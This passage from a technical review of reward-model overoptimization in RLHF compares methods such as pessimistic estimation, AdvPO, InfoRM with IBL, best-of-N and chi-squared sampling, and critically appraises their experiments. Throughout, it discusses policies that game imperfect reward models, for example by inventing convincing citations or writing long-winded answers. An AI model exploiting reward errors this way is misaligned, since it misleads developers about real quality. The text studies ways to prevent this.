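Here c is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), where R is the largest possible difference in reward. (If A has no inverse, they add a small constant to its diagonal.) Their method gives each policy the lowest value that any weights within this limit allow. With φ̄ for the policy's average features and v for the features of a chosen baseline, that value is

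θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f · ℓ(φ̄ − v)

The policy with the highest such value falls short of any comparator by at most 2f · ℓ(φ̄\* − v), where φ̄\* is the comparator's average features. The coverage condition requires ℓ(φ̄\* − v) to be small. The comparator's responses don't have to appear in the data, as long as their average features differ from the baseline in directions that the comparisons cover.

The example in the paper has four possible responses to one prompt. Here n is 1,000, and the table leaves out a feature that is zero for all four:

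| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it | ℓ relative to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 999 | 31.6 |
| X | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The dataset contains 999 comparisons of W with X and one of X with Y. Y is better than X, but the rater in that single comparison has a 27% chance of preferring X. When that happens, training gives the first feature a positive weight, so the greedy method picks W or X and loses at least one point. More comparisons of W with X do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

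Z is the best response, and a policy that always gives it has an infinite C(π). But Z differs from Y exactly as W differs from X, and the data contain 999 comparisons of W and X. With Y as the baseline, a penalty of two standard errors is 0.13 for Z and 4 for W. The paper limits the length of the weight vector to 2, so W's estimated reward can't offset a penalty of 4. The pessimistic method therefore picks Y or Z, and with enough data it reliably picks Z.

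The result depends heavily on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues recommend the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which is X's in this example. Relative to X, W has a length of 1 while Y and Z have lengths of about 31.6, so the same penalty would make the method pick W or X even when the rater correctly prefers Y. The theorem still holds, because Z is poorly covered relative to this baseline. But the baseline determines what the method falls back on when the data are thin, so it should be a response developers would be content to get, not just a common one.

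The bound is too loose to set a penalty for a language model. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(k/n) is 0.2 and a typical comparison has a length of 64, so the bound on its error is 13 points before multiplying by c/γ. With R = 5, dividing by γ makes it 150 times larger. The features of a real reward model also change during training, which makes the reward a nonlinear function of the parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues could prove only a bound with a term that does not shrink as data are added.

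### AdvPO: one adversary for the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turned the idea into a practical method called AdvPO. It uses the last-layer features e(y) of an ordinary reward model. They reason that pretraining makes these features broadly useful, while the last layer's weights come entirely from the preference data and are therefore the less reliable part. The uncertainty of a response is

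b · √(e(y)ᵀM⁻¹e(y)), with M = λI + Σ e(y)e(y)ᵀ

where the sum runs over every response in the preference data and λI keeps M invertible. A developer can calculate M⁻¹ once in advance, so each new response needs only one small calculation and no extra reward models.

However, M can make a direction look well covered when the labels contain no information about it, because M adds up the features of individual responses, while comparisons contain information only about differences. Suppose every pair in the data has features (1, 1) and (1, 0), a case Zhu and colleagues use to explain why their method needs a baseline. The two responses never differ in the first feature, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight, and a response with features (3, 0) could have almost any reward. Yet after 1,000 such comparisons, M gives that response an uncertainty of only 0.095b.

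AdvPO then lets an adversary choose the weights within the confidence region. Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of a set of reference responses, such as the ones people preferred in the data. The worst weights for the policy are

θ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and they give the policy an average advantage of θ̂ · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) over the reference responses. PPO uses these weights to score every response, so a response loses reward if it moves the policy further in an uncertain direction in which the policy has already moved.

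Most ensemble penalties instead use a worst-case estimate for each response separately, which is too cautious when errors cancel across a policy's responses, as they did for responses P and Q in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of the average never exceeds the average uncertainty. They conclude that AdvPO should find better policies because it is less cautious, but this conclusion holds only if the confidence region still contains the true weights. In practice, they tuned the region's size by trying four values of b².

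### AdvPO against ensembles

The first tests used a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters, a policy and a proxy reward model with 7 billion each, and no KL penalty. They ran on two datasets: Anthropic HH, which contains comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains Reddit summaries. On both datasets, the gold reward eventually fell with PPO, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the policy's KL divergence small.

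Feature-based uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily on TL;DR, and using five models did not fix this. These trends show that feature-based uncertainty can signal overoptimization during a run. They are weaker evidence that it can distinguish good responses from bad ones at the same stage of training, which a penalty on individual responses would need to do.

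For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
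| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models, penalty on each response | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA models, penalty on each response | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but the adversary accounts for only part of its lead. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat PPO by 57 points and beat its own version without reference responses by as much, which suggests that most of the gain there came from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO with the same reference responses was 16 points, which could be partly chance with only 100 prompts. On Anthropic HH, with 200 prompts, the reference responses mattered less, and AdvPO led both versions of PPO by about 10 points.

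The ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models had less accurate members, so the test does not separate the quality of the uncertainty estimate from the quality of the reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models but did not train a policy with it. They also chose checkpoints differently for PPO and AdvPO. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which can come well after true quality peaks. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not keep rising, which may have prevented them from choosing a checkpoint that was too late.

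### Compressing the features first

A reward model's last layer may contain many features that have nothing to do with quality. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, remove some of them with an information bottleneck, a training method that makes a network pay for the information it retains about its input. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each response into a normal distribution over 128 or 256 compressed features, draws a sample s from it, and calculates the reward from s. The loss for a pair is

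Bradley–Terry loss + β · [KL(p(s | y_w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s | y_l) ‖ N(0, I))]

The KL terms are zero if every response gets the same standard normal distribution, but then s contains no information about the response and the model can't predict preferences. Training therefore tends to keep only features that help predict preferences. InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset, and 1 to 4 points more accurate on RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparisons.

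Miao and colleagues found that responses which exploited the reward model were outliers among the compressed features. Their penalty, called IBL, subtracts a multiple of

√((s − m)ᵀS⁻¹(s − m))

from the reward, where m and S are the mean and covariance of the compressed features of the starting policy's responses. Unlike a KL penalty, IBL does not discourage a policy from giving the same ordinary response every time. But it does reward moving toward the average. With 128 features, a typical response from the starting policy is about 11 units from m, so at the recommended weight of 0.1 a policy could gain up to about 1.1 points by making its responses more average.

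The formula for IBL resembles ℓ but uses the covariance of responses instead of the covariance of differences. If both responses in every pair are independent draws from the starting policy, the covariance of differences is twice the covariance of responses, so the two measures differ only by a constant factor. Miao and colleagues use this to argue that IBL is a form of pessimism. Their own experiments don't meet the condition, because the starting policies were trained on user-shared ChatGPT conversations, while the comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets. In that case, IBL measures distance from the starting policy and not from the preference data, which is also the weakness of a KL penalty. The argument also assumes a linear reward, but InfoRM calculates its reward with a small neural network.

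### IBL against a KL penalty

The main tests used four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained each policy on equal numbers of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The next table shows the lead of InfoRM with IBL, as wins minus losses in percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both opponents use InfoRM too:

| Model | Helpful, against KL | Helpful, against no penalty | Harmless, against KL | Harmless, against no penalty |
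|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +44.0 | +4.0 | +5.8 | +22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +34.8 | +12.1 | +6.1 | +21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +34.2 | +3.4 | +4.1 | +15.2 |
| Llama3-8B | +45.6 | +5.0 | +6.0 | +25.7 |

On harmlessness prompts, training without a penalty led to some overoptimization. Both penalties helped, and IBL was only slightly better than KL. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM showed no visible overoptimization even without a penalty. The KL penalty greatly reduced quality there, while IBL did not reduce it. IBL's large leads in the first column therefore show that it barely restricts a policy that is doing well, more than they show that it prevents overoptimization. Miao and colleagues tuned the KL weight over eight values, but had to use a single weight for both kinds of prompt.

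Another test used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which made overoptimization less likely. In that test, IBL's lead on harmlessness over using no penalty fell to 8.7 points.

InfoRM with IBL also beat an ensemble with the variance rule, by 50% to 16% on helpfulness and 57% to 11% on harmlessness with Llama2-7B. But InfoRM without a penalty beat the same ensemble by 49% to 16% and 54% to 13%, so nearly all of the lead came from the reward model.

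### Exploits that look like good answers

All these methods use only a response's features, and training determines what those features record. Suppose a policy learns to invent convincing citations, and the reward model gives an answer with invented citations the same features as one with real citations. The feature difference u between the two answers is then zero, and so is ℓ(u). Both answers get the same reward and penalty, whatever the penalty's weight.

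Response C in the earlier example might be a case like this. If the reward models overrate it because their features make it look like a familiar good answer, the feature-based uncertainty will be low too. An ensemble whose members were pretrained separately has some chance of detecting such a response, because one member's features may capture a distinction that another's do not.

Compression could make the problem worse. If every citation in the preference data is real, information about whether a citation is real doesn't help predict the labels, so the bottleneck's training objective favors discarding it. A feature discarded this way may be the one needed to detect a new exploit. The objective also doesn't favor discarding a bias in the labels themselves, such as the preference for length behind response E, because that bias helps predict them. InfoRM's policies still wrote shorter answers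 than those trained with a standard reward model, so some of the usual bias toward length apparently doesn't come from the labels.

The evidence that exploits show up as outliers covers only familiar kinds of exploit. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses as exploits if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic, so any other kind of exploit would have counted as a normal response. They also found that outliers among a standard reward model's features did not reliably correspond to exploits. This is a concern for AdvPO, which uses such features, although Miao and colleagues did not test AdvPO's formula.

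Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might improve the uncertainty estimate. Those layers may still distinguish a real citation from an invented one when the last layer does not. But the average ℓ² over the data equals the number of features, so adding features also raises the uncertainty of ordinary good answers unless the number of comparisons increases to match.

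## What happens as optimization pressure rises

A safeguard that works under light optimization may fail when a developer draws more samples, trains for longer, weakens the penalty or adds another round of training. Theory is clearest about drawing more samples, because the number of samples is the only setting in best-of-N.

### Why more samples eventually hurt

Best-of-N keeps the coverage coefficient at N or below, so the average error on the chosen response can be as large as ε√N, where ε is again the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues weigh this error against the better chance of drawing a good response. Up to constant factors, best-of-N falls short of a comparator policy π\* by at most

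R · C(π\*) · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

where R is the range of the rewards. Suppose R = 1, C(π\*) = 10 and ε = 0.01. Leaving out the constants, the bound is lowest at N ≈ 440, where it is 0.31. By N = 10,000 it has risen to 1, the whole range of the rewards, and guarantees nothing.

Even with the best N, the loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate reduces the loss only about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows as ε√N, and they prove that no choice of N avoids the slower rate in general. The best N also differs between prompts, and a developer usually can't tell what it is.

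Best-of-N does much better if the comparator gives no response a far higher probability than the reference model does. Setting N slightly above the largest ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference model's then brings the loss close to the lowest that any method can guarantee.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more optimization stops improving true quality. True quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) extends the analysis to systems that return k answers and get credit for the best one. Returning more answers reduces the unavoidable loss by a factor of √k, but with k fixed, increasing N doesn't bring the loss to zero.

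### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

In best-of-N, the same number determines how many good responses the sample contains and how far the search can exploit errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}

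where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with an estimated reward below λ get a probability of zero, which is harmless here because the method, unlike χPO, has a separate reward model.

The method draws N responses and finds the λ for which the factor max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} averages 1 over the sample. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an extra draw from the reference model.

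In the earlier example with four responses, the reward model gives its highest score to a bad response that the reference model produces only 0.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.307, so the factor is 1.93 for the safe response and 6.93 for the bad one. The method produces the safe response 96.5% of the time and the bad one 3.5% of the time, so the average true reward is 0.48. It accepts about one in seven draws.

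Best-of-7 also earns 0.48. But best-of-100 earns 0.30, and best-of-1,000 earns only 0.003 because 1,000 samples almost always include the bad response. With the chi-squared method, a larger N only brings the result closer to the intended 0.48.

A developer can still overoptimize with this method by setting β too low. In the same example, β = 0.01 raises the share of the bad response to 26%, and β = 0.001 makes the method return it every time.

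Huang and colleagues prove that once N exceeds roughly R/β, up to a logarithmic factor, the method has the same guarantee as training with a chi-squared penalty, up to constant factors. The guarantee holds for every larger N, although results that start out better than the bound can still worsen until they reach it. With the best β, the bound is proportional to ε√C(π\*), the best possible rate. In the numerical example above, that is 0.03, compared with 0.31 for best-of-N. Sampling from a KL-penalized policy in the same way would take on the order of e^(R/β) draws. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 22,000 draws, compared with a small multiple of ten for the chi-squared method.

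Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. The reward models appear in order of size, from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters:

| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, chi-squared | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N |
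|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +14.3 | +7.6 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +24.5 | +25.4 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +21.1 | +16.2 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

The chi-squared method scores higher than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N made the answers worse than a single sample. The setup also favors the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N.

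They suspect that right-or-wrong grading hides some of the benefit. If all correct answers are equally good, a comparator can raise all their probabilities by the same factor, so its largest ratio equals its average ratio. In that case, best-of-N is already close to optimal. Grading the quality of a proof as well as its final answer might reveal a larger difference.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

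A chi-squared penalty treats all improbable responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them incorrectly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, they instead train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features from the text, then subtract the network's squared prediction error from each response's score. They assume that this error is larger for unusual responses. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage exploration of unfamiliar situations.

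The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 samples per prompt. The predictor learned only from the policy's own answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
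|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement on GSM8K as monotonic, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so the gains there came from choosing typical answers rather than correcting the reward model's scores.

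Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. The paper's example of a response that exploits the reward model is long, wrong and missing the required final line. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably made the response look unfamiliar. A penalty that detects missing lines is useful on GSM8K, but it might not detect a well-formatted wrong answer.

A more accurate predictor did not make a better penalty. Full-size predictors had about half the error of small ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80% with full-size predictors and 81% to 82% with small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a large predictor also learns to predict the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's reduced accuracy from 81% to 75% at the same penalty weight.

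Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty beats plain best-of-N for large N in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on directions in which ordinary responses vary, so anything unfamiliar in a response adds error but no quality. This assumption rules out a response such as D, which was new and excellent. Their main results don't include a direct comparison with the chi-squared method, so their criticism of that method is untested there.

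### How far the experiments went

Most experiments raised the pressure by training for longer or weakening a penalty, and these changes are harder to compare than sample counts. The table lists the strongest pressure for which each main study gave a clear figure. B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.

| Study | Method | Strongest pressure | Model sizes | Judge | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
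| Gao and colleagues | KL penalty | Best of 60,000 (10.0 nats) | Policies 1.2B and 6B, rewards 3M–3B | 6B gold model | No penalty |
| Coste and colleagues | Ensembles | Best of 12,500 (8.4 nats), 10,000 PPO steps | Policy 1.4B, rewards 7M–1.3B | 7B gold model | Single reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining ensembles | Best of 64, KL weight of 0.025 in dialogue | Rewards 220M–3B | Larger T5 model, PaLM 2 | Single model, fine-tuning ensemble |
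| Ahmed and colleagues | Ensemble on a shared network | 15 epochs of PPO | Policy and rewards 1.3B | 6.7B gold model | Single model, separate ensemble |
| Sun and colleagues | PURM | About 3,000 PPO steps | Policy 3B, reward 8B | Model trained on other half of data | Standard and multi-headed models, ensemble |
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvPO | PPO without a KL penalty | Policy and reward 7B | 13B gold model, GPT-4 with human checks | PPO, ensembles |
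| Huang and colleagues, on χPO | χPO | Four passes at β = 0.005 | Policy 1B | GPT-4o | DPO |
| Dai and colleagues | BSPO | 158 steps in the GPT-4o test | Policy 7B, rewards 0.8B–7B | 8B gold model, GPT-4o | PPO, ensembles |
| Ono and colleagues | Reweighted updates | KL weight of 0.001 | Policies 1B–3B | Larger model | Plain training, variance rule, BSPO |
| Huang and colleagues, on best-of-N | Chi-squared sampling | 8,192 samples (8.0 nats) | Policies 2B–7B, rewards 1.4B–7B | Correct answers | Best-of-N |
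| Yu and colleagues | Familiarity penalty | Best of 512 (5.2 nats) | Policy 3B | Correct answers | Best-of-N |

The entries don't form a single scale. A KL weight means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight. How much a training step changes the policy depends on the batch size and the learning rate. A run with no KL penalty can also apply little optimization pressure if it is short.

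Many of the longest runs used gold reward models for evaluation, which are cheap enough to query throughout training. Evaluation by GPT-4o or people costs more and usually covers only a few checkpoints. Evidence is therefore most limited for strong optimization pressure evaluated by a realistic judge. A method that shows no decline by its last checkpoint may still fail with further training.

### Does caution backfire later?

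Many developers follow offline training with an online stage, in which the policy writes new responses and a reward model scores them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline stage makes overoptimization worse, even though it starts the policy closer to the reference model, which might seem safer.

One experiment trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, using three values of β, then trained each resulting policy on GSM8K problems to maximize the average score from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. Damage was measured as the proxy reward minus the accuracy, after dividing each by its starting value. The cumulative damage, which is the area under this gap counting only the periods when it was positive, was 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1.0 and 145.8 for β = 2.38.

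This is weak evidence, because three numbers can fall in six orders and a steady increase would occur by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for the trend, which three points cannot support. They also give a single damage figure for each β, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs.

Their explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve other than exploiting the reward models. However, the three policies had nearly identical entropy, a measure of this variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative policy even gained a little entropy during online training.

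The theory doesn't support the explanation either. The paper states that entropy never rises as β increases, but the calculation in its appendix leads to the opposite conclusion. In general, entropy can rise or fall as β increases. Suppose the reference model gives a worse response 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time. As β falls from a high value, the policy becomes more varied until it gives each response half the time, and then less varied as it settles on the better one.

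The damage total for the run with the lowest β may also not be comparable with the others. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, and in this run it reached about −3 million. The formula adds roughly 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid division by zero, so a gap this large could arise if accuracy was zero in the first batch and later reached about 36%, which would be a large improvement.

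The runs also differed in their online stage, because Sahoo and colleagues made the weight of the online KL penalty proportional to β. They also took the training prompts from the GSM8K test set they used to measure accuracy. The experiment is therefore not a good reason to reduce offline caution, although these problems don't prove that such caution helps later. A guarantee for an offline policy doesn't extend to later training against a different reward model.

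### Losing good responses under a correct reward

Training can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a policy can almost stop producing the best responses while its average reward is still rising. They call this coverage collapse. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce one of the best responses. This differs from C(π), which describes how well the data cover the policy.

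They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One step changes a response's score by

learning rate · probability of the response · (its reward − average reward)

A common response that is only somewhat better than average can therefore gain more probability than the best response, if the best one is rarer. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, and a good one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many worthless responses. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises the good response's probability from 50% to 50.6% but lowers the best one's from 16.67% to 16.61%. The average reward still rises, from 0.617 to 0.621.

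The loss is small in this example, but it can be extreme. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response. During training, that number grows exponentially in 1/√δ before the policy gets within a small δ of the best possible reward. The policy then hardly ever samples the best response, so learning stalls for a very long time. The result assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

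A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent the collapse. For the policy to come within δ of the best reward, the penalty's weight must be on the order of δ or smaller. A penalty that weak starts to constrain the policy only after most of the coverage is lost.

The remedy is to use a strong KL penalty but repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round makes a modest change that preserves coverage, and the changes add up. Huang and colleagues prove that several common algorithms with such resets efficiently reach a near-optimal policy when training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

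With a learned reward, however, resets also raise the optimization pressure. An exact KL-penalized round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/β) before rescaling. After K rounds with resets, the factor is exp(K · r̂/β), the same as for one round with a KL weight of β/K. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that repeating such updates indefinitely leaves only the highest-scoring response. Resets are much safer when the reward comes from checking an answer than when it comes from a reward model whose errors the policy can exploit.

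### Sampling without new labels

In all these cases, the preference data stay fixed while the policy changes. New responses from the policy can help in two ways, depending on whether anyone labels them.

*The Importance of Online Data* uses unlabeled responses to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, though they add no information about quality. DPO controls this distance only through the stored pairs, so a small error on those pairs doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses and DPO underestimates both of their rewards by 0.01. With β = 0.1, a policy that fits those estimates can give each response about 10% less probability than it should. The missing probability can go to a third response that the reference model never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

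The paper's method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own samples. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 46.4% with HyPO, up from 42.2% with DPO, and its KL fell from 45 to 27 nats. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and KL fell from 69 to 49 nats. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did when training continued for five passes over the data.

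### Labeling what the policy writes

If people label the policy's new responses, the data distribution shifts toward the policy's. C(π) equals 1 for a batch drawn from the current policy π.

An overrated response that appears once in 100,000 draws has only about a 10% chance of being in a dataset of 10,000 responses. But once a policy has learned to exploit the error and give that response 3% of the time, a batch of 1,000 new responses will contain about 30 copies, which provide the evidence needed to correct the error.

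Kim and colleagues analyze a version of DPO that repeats this process. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, a rater labels them, and DPO trains the next policy on the new pairs. A better policy produces more informative pairs, which lead to a still better policy. Let C be a coverage coefficient measured in features, D the largest possible distance between the parameters of the starting and target policies, and δ the error a developer will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

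offline, in the worst case: C/δ²
with fresh labels: the larger of D²/δ² and C

For C = 1,000, D = 5 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 10 million comparisons offline and 250,000 with fresh labels. Both approaches need on the order of C comparisons before they learn anything useful, so fresh labels help little if the starting policy almost never writes a good response. Coverage collapse could create the same problem partway through training.

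The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a rater whose labels follow the true preferences. If an AI model provides the labels, the policy learns that model's preferences, including its mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on practical alignment tasks, training on the policy's own responses produced steady improvement from round to round and better results than training on responses from another source.

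### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

When new labels are available, an uncertain reward can be a reason to ask for a label instead of avoiding the response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a system that chooses what to label based on uncertainty from a lack of data. Its reward model represents a distribution of possible reward functions instead of a single one.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends comparing responses that seem almost equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that a label gives about a reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and less than 0.007 when they differ by five points, so a label on a near-tie gives about 38 times as much information. But if many labels have already established that two responses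 are tied, another one adds little.

Some uncertain rewards have little effect on the policy. In a navigation task in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), labels help most at places that have uncertain rewards and lie on a reachable path to a valuable destination. The equivalent for a language model would be to label responses that have uncertain rewards and that the policy is likely to give.

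A stronger AI model can provide the extra labels during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that compares two responses directly and estimates the difference in their rewards, which avoids an arbitrary zero point. The model calculates its uncertainty from the features of the pair, much as AdvPO does for a single response. Pairs with high uncertainty go to a slower language model that reasons before it answers. The potential gain is large. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

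Xu and colleagues found that sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number of random pairs, both on benchmarks and for the trained policy. They deliberately ignored uncertainty that comes from disagreement among raters.

Choosing which responses to label by their uncertainty still misses errors that the reward models share. Among the five invented responses, B has by far the largest variance, so it would be labeled first, although the penalty already rules it out. C scores highest with the penalty applied, but the reward models agree on it, so it would not be chosen for labeling. Labeling the responses the policy produces would reveal that C is bad. Once the reward models are trained on those labels, D scores highest with the penalty applied, and further labels confirm that D is excellent.

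Under a support constraint, fresh labels from the same raters would only confirm the inflated score of E, the long-winded answer, and the policy would never produce D. Fresh labels are more useful with an uncertainty penalty in this example, because the policy can produce responses outside the existing data, which raters can then label. With a support constraint, a developer would have to collect labels on some responses outside the boundary before moving it.

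Updating the reward model without new labels saves annotation work but is less reliable. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal features and retrain its final layers after every policy update. This raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, and by 6.3 points on Reddit summaries. The method trains on the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest in each group, and treats the higher-scoring one as better. If the reward model mistakenly scores C highest, the update reinforces that mistake.
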